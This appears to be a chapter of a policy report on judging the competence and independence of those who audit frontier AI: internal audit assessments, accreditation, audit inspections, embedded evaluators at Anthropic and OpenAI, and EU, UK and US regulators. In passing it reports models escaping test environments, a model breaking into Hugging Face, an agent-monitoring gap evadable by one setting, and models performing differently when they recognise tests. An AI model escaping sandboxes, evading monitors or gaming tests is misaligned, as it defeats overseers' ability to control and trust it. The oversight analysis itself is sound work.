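The Institute of Internal Auditors' *External Quality Assessment Report* (2026) on the Office of the City Auditor in Edmonton, Canada, shows what the process involves. A city government differs greatly from an AI company, but the standards are the same. Four assessors from the Institute's own assessment service did the work online in one week in December 2025. It went roughly like this:

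1. The office prepared information about itself, and the service surveyed its staff and the people who deal with them.
2. The assessors read the office's manual and other records.
3. They interviewed audit committee members, senior executives, the city's external auditors, the City Auditor and the office's staff.
4. They examined working papers and reports from a sample of past audits.
5. They rated the office on 52 standards, then on the 15 principles that group them, and then overall.
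6. They recommended an improvement, and the office replied with a plan and a deadline.

#### Which files the assessors sample

The Edmonton report does not give the sample size. Under the rules for assessors in the IIA Netherlands' *Scaling Guidelines, based on GIAS* (2024), the default sample is four files, usually from the past six to eighteen months, with more if four would not be representative. The short period makes sense because the aim is to judge the function as it is now.

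A sample of four audit files can easily include none on AI. If a function did 20 audits in the period, two of them on AI, and the assessors pick four at random, the chance that they see neither AI audit is (16 × 15) ÷ (20 × 19), or about 63%. The function could then pass without the assessors having looked at any of its AI work.

#### How they rate conformance

The current scale has four ratings. A function "fully conforms" with a standard if it meets every requirement. It "generally conforms" if it misses at least one requirement but still achieves the standard's purpose. The two lower ratings, partial conformance and nonconformance, mean it does not achieve that purpose, and under the Dutch guidelines they differ in how much work it would take to correct the shortfall.

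Edmonton's office fully conformed with 41 of the 52 standards and generally conformed with the other 11, including the standard on competency. This gave it an overall rating of "generally achieves". The assessors called the team "highly credentialled", and their only recommendation was that the office explain its annual plan better to the city's executives, so a reader can't tell which competency requirement the office missed. The assessors acknowledged that the ratings involve considerable judgement and that others could reach different conclusions.

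The Dutch guidelines try to make ratings more consistent by setting rules for how the ratings of individual requirements affect those of standards, principles and the function as a whole. If assessors give the worst rating to the requirement that auditors take on only work they can do, the function fails the competency standard, the competency principle and the whole assessment. But a function that only partially achieves the competency principle can still "generally achieve" the standards overall if it does well enough on the other principles. Assessors may also depart from the formula for the overall rating if they explain why. A board should therefore read the competency rating itself and ask for the reasons behind it.

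Readers also need to check which scale the assessors used. UNICEF (2025) announced that its internal audit "generally conforms" with the standards. That was the top rating when the assessment took place in 2024, but it is the second-best on the new scale.

#### Who sees the result

The board should receive the complete results directly from the assessors, so that the head of internal audit cannot edit them first. The public has no right to see them. The Edmonton report is marked confidential and for internal use only, but it is available on the city's website.

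Even the board may not see everything an assessor finds. The Institute of Internal Auditors - Australia's *Factsheet* (2026) describes an optional "pre-assessment", in which an independent assessor identifies weaknesses so that the function can deal with them before the formal assessment. The audit committee generally does not see the pre-assessment report. A pre-assessment can lead to real improvements, and a function that fixes its problems deserves a better rating. But the board should also ask for the pre-assessment report, because it may show that the auditors lacked important skills until a few months ago.

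#### What the assessment leaves out

An external quality assessment is good at finding an audit team that lacks independence, ignores its own procedures or reaches conclusions its evidence does not support. It is much weaker at showing whether the team finds the faults in what it audits. Kahl lists two good practices on competency from these assessments: a training plan for each auditor and an annual review against a list of skills. Both are sensible, but a team could follow them and still miss a serious flaw in a model.

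The Institute's assessment manual also has a five-level maturity scale. Internal Auditor's *On the Frontlines* explains that it runs from "initial", where the work is reactive, to "optimizing", where internal audit has strategic value to the business. The second-highest level involves using data analytics and technology, which again is different from being able to audit AI.

A board can fix some of these problems without waiting for new standards, because it approves the scope and timing of the assessment and the assessors' competencies. It can require that one assessor has audited AI systems, that the sample includes every recent AI audit, and that the assessors repeat at least one technical test themselves. It can also order an assessment every two years. Suitable assessors are scarce and these measures would cost more, but a frontier developer can afford them.

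### Signs that an internal audit function is failing

Between assessments, a board member can learn a lot from a few audit files and the list of unfinished fixes.

An audit that checks only whether documents exist is a bad sign. The auditor will write in the working papers that they "obtained the policy" or "confirmed that a procedure is in place", but never that they repeated a test, traced a decision or tried to bypass a control. Checking documents is a reasonable start, especially for a new control with no history. If the team does nothing more in its second or third audit of the same control, it probably lacks the skill or the access to go further.

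A long run of AI audits with no technical findings may be a sign of weak auditing. It may also mean that the controls are good, so the board should compare the audits with what other people found. If internal audit approved the company's test environments in March and a model escaped from one in June, someone should find out whether the auditors tested the part that failed. Setting a target for the number of findings would be a mistake, because auditors would report trivial problems to meet it. The Institute's standards list this way of measuring performance among the things that may impair objectivity.

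The board should also check where the technical specialists came from. Borrowing an engineer from another part of the company is legitimate, but borrowing one from the team under review means the team is partly auditing itself. The names in the audit file may not show this, so the board can compare them with an organisation chart from the time. Even an engineer from another team may be lenient with the people under review if, in three months, they will all be working for the same manager again.

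Overdue fixes are the easiest sign to measure, but an overall completion rate can hide serious ones. If managers have completed 45 of 50 agreed fixes, internal audit can report a 90% completion rate even if the other five all concern access to model weights and are more than a year late. The board should see the age and severity of each unfinished fix, and whether an auditor tested the completed ones or relied on a manager's word.

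Managers are responsible for making the fixes, so a delay does not prove that the auditors are incompetent, but the auditors are responsible for how they respond to it. Under the standards, the head of internal audit may conclude from slow progress that managers have accepted more risk than the company allows. The head should raise this with those managers, then with senior management, and then with the board if nobody resolves it. If the board first hears about a serious fix when it is already a year late, the head of internal audit should explain why the board wasn't told sooner.

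## Assessing outside auditors and evaluators

In November 2026, Desai criticised the White House Accord for requiring independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what counts as independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm, Schellman, sells such assessments, but she is right about the gap. A developer could comply by hiring the firm that helped design its safety controls, or one whose auditors have never tested a model.

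Desai also distinguished technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who understand controls and evidence. Neither background prepares someone to assess every part of an AI system. An evaluator might show that a model can write working malware but never ask who approved its release, while an accountant might check every approval without noticing that the malware test was too easy.

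A board committee must decide how far to rely on an assessor's report. So must a regulator that accepts outside audits because it lacks the staff to do its own. If either leaves that judgement to the company that hired the assessor, the company is in effect vouching for itself.

### Accrediting firms

Accreditation is formal recognition by an authorised body that an assessor is competent to do a defined kind of assessment. National bodies such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in the United Kingdom accredit firms in many fields. For AI management, they rely on several international standards:

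| Standard | Who has to meet it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company that builds or uses AI | Policies, responsibilities and risk assessments for managing AI |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | A firm that certifies management systems of any kind | Impartiality, competent staff, how to run an audit |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | A firm that certifies companies under ISO/IEC 42001 | What its auditors must know about AI, and how much time an audit needs |
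| ISO/IEC 17011 | The accreditation body | How to assess and monitor the firms it accredits |

The accreditation body reviews the firm's procedures and auditor training records, and sends someone to watch the auditors audit a client. It repeats some of these checks in later years and can suspend the accreditation. The customer therefore knows that a qualified outsider has seen the firm do an audit.

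The main limitation is that ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI, so an auditor can award the certificate without testing a model. Schellman certified Anthropic under this standard in January 2025, and in 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had got out of test environments. The certificate was not necessarily wrong, because it covered Anthropic's processes and not the strength of its test environments. But a board that took it as evidence about the models would have been misled.

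Verma and colleagues describe a related arrangement in EU law, under which governments designate "notified bodies" to assess some high-risk AI systems. Notified bodies already assess medical devices, with a mixed record. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French breast implant maker, while PIP was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the evidence until French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

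Accreditation for testing laboratories, under ISO/IEC 17025, is closer to what a model evaluator does, because it lists the particular tests a laboratory is competent to run. But it requires agreement on the tests first. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that developers may have trained their models to do well on existing alignment tests. Until that changes, accreditation could show that a laboratory runs a test properly, but not whether the results are useful.

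### Certifying individuals

Certificates for outside auditors have much the same weakness as those for internal auditors, because a written exam mostly tests knowledge of auditing. Courses for lead auditors under ISO/IEC 42001 typically last five days and teach how to audit a management system.

A better example comes from computer security, where candidates for the Offensive Security Certified Professional certificate get almost 24 hours to break into computers they have never seen, and another 24 hours to write a report explaining how they did it. A similar exam for AI evaluators could give candidates a model with a hidden dangerous ability, along with a test report that missed it. The exam would not reveal a candidate's conflicts of interest.

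The United Kingdom plans to build a profession of AI assessors around certified individuals. In September 2025, its technology department published a roadmap for AI assurance, its term for assessing and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. The department considered accrediting firms but preferred to start with people, partly because technical standards for AI were still immature. It planned to form a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, list the skills assessors need, and lay the groundwork for certifying or registering assessors. It also promised £11 million to develop new assurance methods.

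Starting with individual assessors rather than firms makes sense, because a good assessor can learn a new test, while a firm accredited for an old one may have to apply again. The code of ethics will be the easiest part to write, but signing it doesn't show that an assessor is skilled. The scheme would probably be most useful to an organisation such as a hospital, which may have to choose between two consultants it knows nothing about. It would probably be less useful to a frontier developer's board, which needs evidence about a whole team and about much rarer skills.

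### The European Union's code of practice

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to have their models tested by "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", in the words quoted by Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. According to the code, an evaluation team should combine technical expertise with knowledge of the specific risk. It gives several indications of technical expertise:

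- a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk;
- having designed a widely used or peer-reviewed evaluation method;
- three years of work in a directly relevant field.

These requirements are much more specific than the Accord's. The qualifications have to match the risk, so a company cannot count an expert on hacking as an expert on pathogens. Having designed a widely used test is the best evidence of competence on the list, since many other people have had the chance to find the test's flaws. Three years in a field is the weakest, because someone can work that long without ever finding a serious fault.

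The company initially decides whether its evaluators qualify. It may go without them if its model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. If the search fails, the company must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is reasonable while experts are scarce, but a company could exploit it by offering poor terms and then reporting that nobody suitable had applied.

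### Inspecting finished audits

Accreditation and qualifications mostly show whether an assessor should be able to do a good audit. Inspectors can check whether the assessor did one. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and most others at least every three years:

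1. Inspectors choose some of the firm's finished audits, mostly ones they consider risky and a few at random.
2. They read the working papers on the hardest parts of each audit and question the people who did the work.
3. They send the firm written comments, and the firm replies.
4. The PCAOB publishes a report that describes the deficiencies in each audit but does not name the client.
5. It keeps its criticisms of the firm's quality controls secret, and publishes them only if the firm fails to fix the problems within a year.

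The most serious deficiency is an audit opinion issued without enough evidence. Inspectors found this in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest American firms, the figure fell from 26% to 20%. Inspectors look for risky audits, so these rates are higher than they would be in a random sample. They still show how often qualified, licensed accountants fall short in a field with decades of settled rules.

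The best evidence that inspection improves audits comes from foreign companies listed in the United States. In 2016, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared these companies' auditors in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with those in countries that refused. Auditors exposed to inspection more often warned that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Countries that refuse inspections may differ in other ways, so the comparison is less conclusive than an experiment.

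Inspection also seems to have driven out weak auditors. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the 2002 reforms, and that these firms tended to be of lower quality than those that stayed. This is encouraging, but AI has far fewer assessors, so losing some would matter more.

Publishing the reports may have mattered less than the inspections. In 2010, Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found that companies did not appear to use the reports when choosing auditors. The reports contain no overall rating, and the criticisms of quality control, probably the most useful part for a customer, usually stay secret.

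Audit firms can also cheat on inspections. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review, and reworked some of the files. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An inspector of AI assessors would have to keep its choice of audits secret and copy the working papers as soon as each audit ended.

### A proposal for frontier AI auditors

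*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes a programme that would combine most of these methods. It would offer a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further endorsements in subjects such as alignment, cybersecurity and biosecurity. Firms could earn accreditation based on their certified staff and quality controls. People without a certificate could still work on audits in limited roles, which would help academics gain experience.

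Few organisations have all the expertise needed to audit a frontier developer, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms subcontract or form consortia. One lead auditor would be responsible for the whole audit, including the parts done by others. They suggest that lead auditors may also need to sign their findings, partly because a respectable firm could otherwise act as a front for a subcontractor who does all the work.

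Brundage and colleagues propose the strictest independence rules for the lead auditor, who should own no shares in the company. Others on the team may own shares if they disclose them, because excluding all shareholders could leave too few experts. Pay should never depend on the audit's result, and no audit firm should depend heavily on one client. In other industries, the limit is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the Accord, for equal fees, would get 16.7% of its income from each and exceed both limits. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit.

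One proposal for quality control is a body modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board that could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Its methods would include giving a second auditor the same access as the first and checking whether both reach the same conclusion. Repeating an audit is expensive, but it would expose careless work that no exam could detect.

California may become the first state to require independent verifiers inside frontier AI developers. According to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order directs state agencies to gather experts and recommend new rules. Under one proposal, the verifiers would check the developers' safety frameworks and assess their safety tests. In September 2026 Newsom named four advisers, including Gillian Hadfield, who has long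 argued that governments should license private organisations to regulate AI companies.

The order also speeds up two state measures, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct. SB 813, as introduced the same year, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers. Enrolment makes it easier to find and remove bad auditors, but it does not show that the rest are competent. The advisers have not yet settled what a verifier would have to know.

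Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested frontier models through an interface much like the one customers use. An embedded assessor works inside the company, ideally with the same access as an employee. METR did the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an agent could avoid it if someone changed a single setting.

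In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outsiders employee-like access. Anthropic started with six people from METR. They can use its internal tools almost as freely as its own risk assessment team can, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). OpenAI followed in November with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out their terms in detail, and two of the four, Apollo Research and Transluce, published their own accounts.

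| Assessor | Scale | Task | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Assess the risks of Anthropic's models | Its own reports, which Anthropic cannot veto but can redact |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports, subject to redaction |
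| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test its monitoring | Its findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | Results on released models only, subject to redaction |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers | Study the inside of models to monitor and debug training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

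OpenAI's terms are the more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like". Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and can publish what those employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

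Giving evaluators wider access does not guarantee that the public sees more. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed that Anthropic could veto their review, although it removed nothing. Under the newer terms, Anthropic has no veto. But METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust, which makes METR's competence more important. METR was at least free to disclose the redactions, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right at OpenAI. Transluce will give its full findings, including those the public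 cannot see, to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board.

Much less is public about how the two companies judged the assessors' competence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise as a requirement, including an understanding of how evaluations can go wrong, but people of very different ability could meet that requirement. OpenAI has to approve each member of Transluce's team, but the published screening criteria cover security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, not skill.

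Outsiders can still judge the assessors by their past work. METR has the strongest public record. Besides finding the gap in Anthropic's monitoring, METR (2026) concluded in May that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its own conclusion. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. These conclusions show that METR did more than repeat what it was told. Apollo has published research with OpenAI on how models behave differently when they recognise a test, which is directly relevant to its task.

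An assessor's record of faults found does not show how many it missed. Access and time also limit what even a skilled team can find. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argued in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

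### Scarce expertise and independence

The people best able to assess frontier models tend to have worked for the companies that build them, or to know people who do. Charnock and colleagues write that judging whether alignment techniques will work on future models takes expertise comparable to a senior alignment researcher's. Most people with that expertise could earn far more at a developer than at a nonprofit.

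*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. He also considered METR too small and noted that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are evidence that it does not simply approve whatever it sees, but they do not address Anthropic's power to revoke its authority.

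Goodfire's position at OpenAI is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. A board should not count Goodfire as an independent assessor, even though it may well make OpenAI's models safer.

Suppose a board has to choose between an expert with close ties to the company, who finds 90% of faults but may not report them all, and a stranger who finds 30% and reports them all. The expert would disclose more faults than the stranger unless they hid at least two thirds of their findings, because a third of 90% is 30%. But this comparison counts all faults equally, and the findings a friendly expert leaves out are likely to be the ones that matter most.

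A board can often avoid choosing between expertise and independence by dividing the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of a developer could do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors, under a lead auditor with no such ties. The lead would still need to know enough to notice when a subcontractor plays down a problem, so this reduces but does not remove the need for independent experts. Financial ties are easier to deal with than personal ones. Transluce, for instance, is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, although it still needs OpenAI's permission for the larger assessment they hope to do in 2027.

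Relying on a few good assessors creates another risk. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and helps the EU's AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute. If its methods miss a problem, several developers and the public bodies that oversee them could all miss it too. A board that already uses METR would therefore learn more from a second assessor with different training, even a somewhat less skilled one, than from a team of METR's usual collaborators.

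## Assessing a regulator

A company that distrusts its outside assessor can hire another, but nobody can choose a different regulator. If a regulator is too weak to find faults, only the ministers and legislators who control its budget and powers can do much to strengthen it. They need to know whether the regulator lacks skills, money or legal authority, because each problem has a different remedy.

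### What to examine

| What to examine | What to ask for | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and skills | How many people can do each task, such as testing a model or checking a bias audit | A headcount may include people who work on grants or policy |
| Pay and turnover | Salaries compared with those at AI companies, the share of technical staff who left last year, how long posts stay empty | Low turnover may mean that nobody else wants to hire the staff |
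| Technical tools | Computing power, testing software and secure rooms for confidential material | Staff may have tools they never use |
| Powers | What the regulator can demand, from whom and at what stage of a model's development | A regulator may have a power that it has never dared to use |
| Cases | How many it opened and closed, how each began and how it ended | A regulator can close cases quickly by dismissing them |

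Turnover matters even when headcount is stable. If a quarter of a 40-person unit leaves each year, the unit has to hire ten people to stay the same size, and the new hires won't know the earlier cases.

Counts of cases are the hardest to interpret. Suppose two regulators each review 100 companies, and the first finds 5 violations while the second finds 30. The first regulator may be worse at finding violations, or its companies may have committed fewer. The only way to tell is for someone else to check the same companies. Auditors have now done this for one AI law, in New York.

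### Article 70 of the EU AI Act

Article 70 of the AI Act is one of the few legal provisions that specify what an AI regulator's staff must know. It covers the national authorities, which supervise most AI systems. Each of the 27 member states must have at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on sale, and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that assess some high-risk systems before sale.

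According to the European Commission's *Article 70* page, each authority must have enough permanently available staff with deep knowledge of:

- how AI works;
- data, and the computing used to process it;
- security against hackers;
- the protection of personal data;
- people's fundamental rights;
- risks to health and safety.

Staff must also know the existing standards and legal requirements. Hardly anyone has in-depth knowledge of all these subjects, so the requirement can realistically only mean that the staff must cover them collectively. The article does not define "sufficient" or "in-depth", so an authority with a single AI specialist could claim to comply.

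States must also assess these competence and resource requirements every year and update them if necessary. This duty covers only the requirements themselves, so a state could revise its list of skills each year without testing whether anyone has them.

The third duty is to report to the Commission on each authority's money and staff and assess whether they are adequate. The first report was due by 2 August 2025 and the next is due two years later. The Commission passes the reports to the European AI Board, which has one representative from each state and can make recommendations. The states therefore assess their own authorities and discuss the results with each other. Article 70 does not require anyone to publish the reports.

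The European Commission asked the member states for very little detail. In its June 2025 letter, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, it requested the report in one sentence that repeats the wording of the Act. It included no template and did not ask for numbers of technical staff or vacancies. Elsewhere in the letter, it asked how notifying authorities make sure they have enough competent people, including experts in AI and law, but it did not ask this about market surveillance authorities, which will do most of the enforcement.

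Without a reporting template, one state can count every lawyer who has attended an AI course as an expert, while another counts only engineers. The Commission could fix this before the 2027 reports by asking states, for each subject in Article 70, how many full-time staff know it, how many posts are vacant, and in which recent case staff used that knowledge.

### Which states have named an authority

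Many EU states missed the first deadline for naming their regulators under the AI Act, in August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that, a week before the deadline, 13 states had not announced any authorities and 21 had not submitted a law to implement the Act. It attributed the delays to disputes over which body would get the powers (as in France), slow legislatures (as in Luxembourg), and politics (as in Germany, which had just held an early election).

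Progress since then has been slow. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, counted eight states on the Commission's list of national contact points in March 2026. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marks three of the eight, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting a final decision. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, had a fuller count in June 2026:

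| Status | States |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of authority designated (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| One authority designated, or plans announced (12) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| No authority designated (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

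Sources can conflict even on whether a country has named a supervisor. *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), an article in the Danish newspaper B.T., reported in August that Denmark had not yet named a national supervisor. But a Danish law had named three a year earlier. Both could be right if the law covers only some of the Act's rules.

Neither the Commission's list nor the Future of Life Institute's table shows which states have sent in a report on resources. Six states have no authority, so they can hardly have reported properly on staffing.

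#### Ireland's missing expertise

Ireland named 15 market surveillance authorities in September 2025, and its government said it was among the few states fully ready to enforce the Act, according to Euronews (2025). A survey published two months earlier by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, suggested otherwise. The group had written to nine bodies, such as the Ombudsman for Children, that will be able to demand documents about high-risk systems to protect people's rights. According to the Law Society Gazette's *‘More resources needed for AI regulators’* (2025), seven replied, none of them had received extra resources, and the government had told some to expect none.

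Kris Shrishak of the council said that the new powers require deep technical knowledge of AI, and that as far as the council knew, only the Data Protection Commission had it. The finding about resources comes from the bodies themselves, so it is fairly reliable. The finding about expertise is a critic's opinion, and nobody tested the staff. The survey also covered the bodies that protect rights, most of which are not among the 15 market surveillance authorities. The EU has since postponed the main rules on high-risk systems until December 2027, which gives the bodies some time to prepare.

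One advantage of Ireland's arrangement is that a medical device regulator already understands hospitals. But if each of the 15 authorities needs two AI specialists, so that it doesn't depend on one person, Ireland has to find 30. It planned to open a National AI Office by August 2026 to coordinate the authorities, and a shared team of specialists there would probably be more realistic.

### The EU AI Office

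The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Reports of its size vary because they count different groups:

| Group | Staff | Date in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | Over 140 | June | Commission's reply to a member of the European Parliament |
| The two units that enforce the Act | 71 | About 1 August | Politis |
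| AI safety unit, which covers the most advanced models | 36 to just over 40 | June to September | The Commission's reply and press reports |

The reply reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) adds that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That is encouraging for hacking risks, but it doesn't show who would judge a test for biological weapons. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the lowest figure.

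The office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fortune (2026) reported that it may also interview company staff during investigations. It first used the new powers on 1 September, when it sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). The two enforcement units have 71 people, or just over two per company, and these people have other duties, while METR alone has six people inside Anthropic.

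The office's powers also have a gap that more staff would not close. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a New York Times investigation which found that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. It is therefore unclear whether the office could act on OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

#### Who the office is hiring

*EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis) reports that the two enforcement units expect about 40 more posts in 2027. The best public evidence of the skills they want is the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). It lists ten kinds of technology specialist, including experts in model evaluation, the security of model weights, loss of control, and chemical and biological risks. It states requirements better than Article 70 does, because it names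 tasks that somebody could watch a candidate do, such as running a model evaluation.

The terms are less impressive:

- The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six years at most.
- Candidates must be EU citizens and know two EU languages.
- They must pass a general multiple-choice test for Commission contract staff.
- The posts depend on a budget that the EU had yet to agree.

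The call requires lawyers to have two or three years' relevant experience and paralegals to have two, but sets no minimum for technology specialists. This lets the office hire a brilliant 23-year-old, which is sensible in such a young field. It also means outsiders cannot infer much about someone's competence from the office hiring them as a specialist.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that at least two of the office's staff had left that year for the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued that the office needed more than 200 people working on the AI rules. The office then had about 85 staff, about 30 of them working on the AI Act. It has grown a lot since, but in autumn 2026 Voss still thought enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

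#### The scientific panel

The office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 for two-year terms. The panel can alert the office to systemic risks and advise it on how to evaluate models. National authorities can also ask the panel for help, which could be very valuable to a small state with no AI specialists.

The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) asked for applicants with a doctorate or equivalent experience who were independent of AI providers. The rules also call for one to three experts from each of the EU member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, so nationality can decide as many as 30 of the panel's 60 places. According to Springlex's *Article 3 Selection criteria and composition of the scientific panel*, the minimum for each country applies only if it has qualified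 applicants and the panel can still cover all the relevant subjects. At most a fifth of the members can come from elsewhere, although many of the leading researchers on frontier models work in the United States or the United Kingdom.

The Commission published the full list of the scientific panel's members, each of whom must publicly declare their interests (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). Outsiders can therefore look up the members' research and check for conflicts of interest, which they can't do for most of the AI Office's own staff. However, the panel only advises, and the office decides when to consult it and what to do with its advice.

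### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom built up technical skill before giving anyone legal power over frontier models. Its AI Security Institute, which opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer. By early 2025 it had more than 150 staff. That year it advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, far more than most civil servants earn but less than a frontier developer would pay.

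The institute tests models by agreement with the companies and cannot fine them or stop a release. It has plenty of competence but lacks legal authority, which is one part of capability. The AI Office has that authority but fewer experts to use it.

The UK's regulators each cover one sector or subject. In February 2024 the government asked them to publish their approach to AI by the end of April, including how their current skills compared with what they needed. More than a dozen did so. The communications regulator, Ofcom, reported that it had about 60 AI experts. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, whose annual budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2016, warned that it could do only a limited amount.

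These statements are more useful to the public than the Article 70 reports because anyone can read them, but they have the same weakness. Each regulator wrote its own and decided who counted as an expert, so Ofcom's figure of 60 cannot be compared with another regulator's.

In May 2024, a House of Commons committee said that the £10 million the government had offered regulators to improve their AI skills was clearly insufficient. Shared equally among a dozen regulators, the money would have come to about £830,000 each, which might pay for a few specialists for a year or two.

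### The United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, does similar work to the British institute and also cannot itself fine developers. Outsiders have to judge it mostly by the evaluations it publishes. In September 2025 the center compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

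The published evaluation is decent evidence of the center's technical skill, because other researchers can repeat much of the work. It is poor evidence of the center's independence, because the American government wanted to show that Chinese models were inferior. The evaluation does not show how the center would handle an equally embarrassing result about an American company.

In May 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on how financial regulators oversee AI. It found that the credit union regulator had only limited guidance on managing model risk and no authority to examine the technology companies that supply credit unions with AI. The regulator could improve its guidance itself, but only Congress could grant it that authority.

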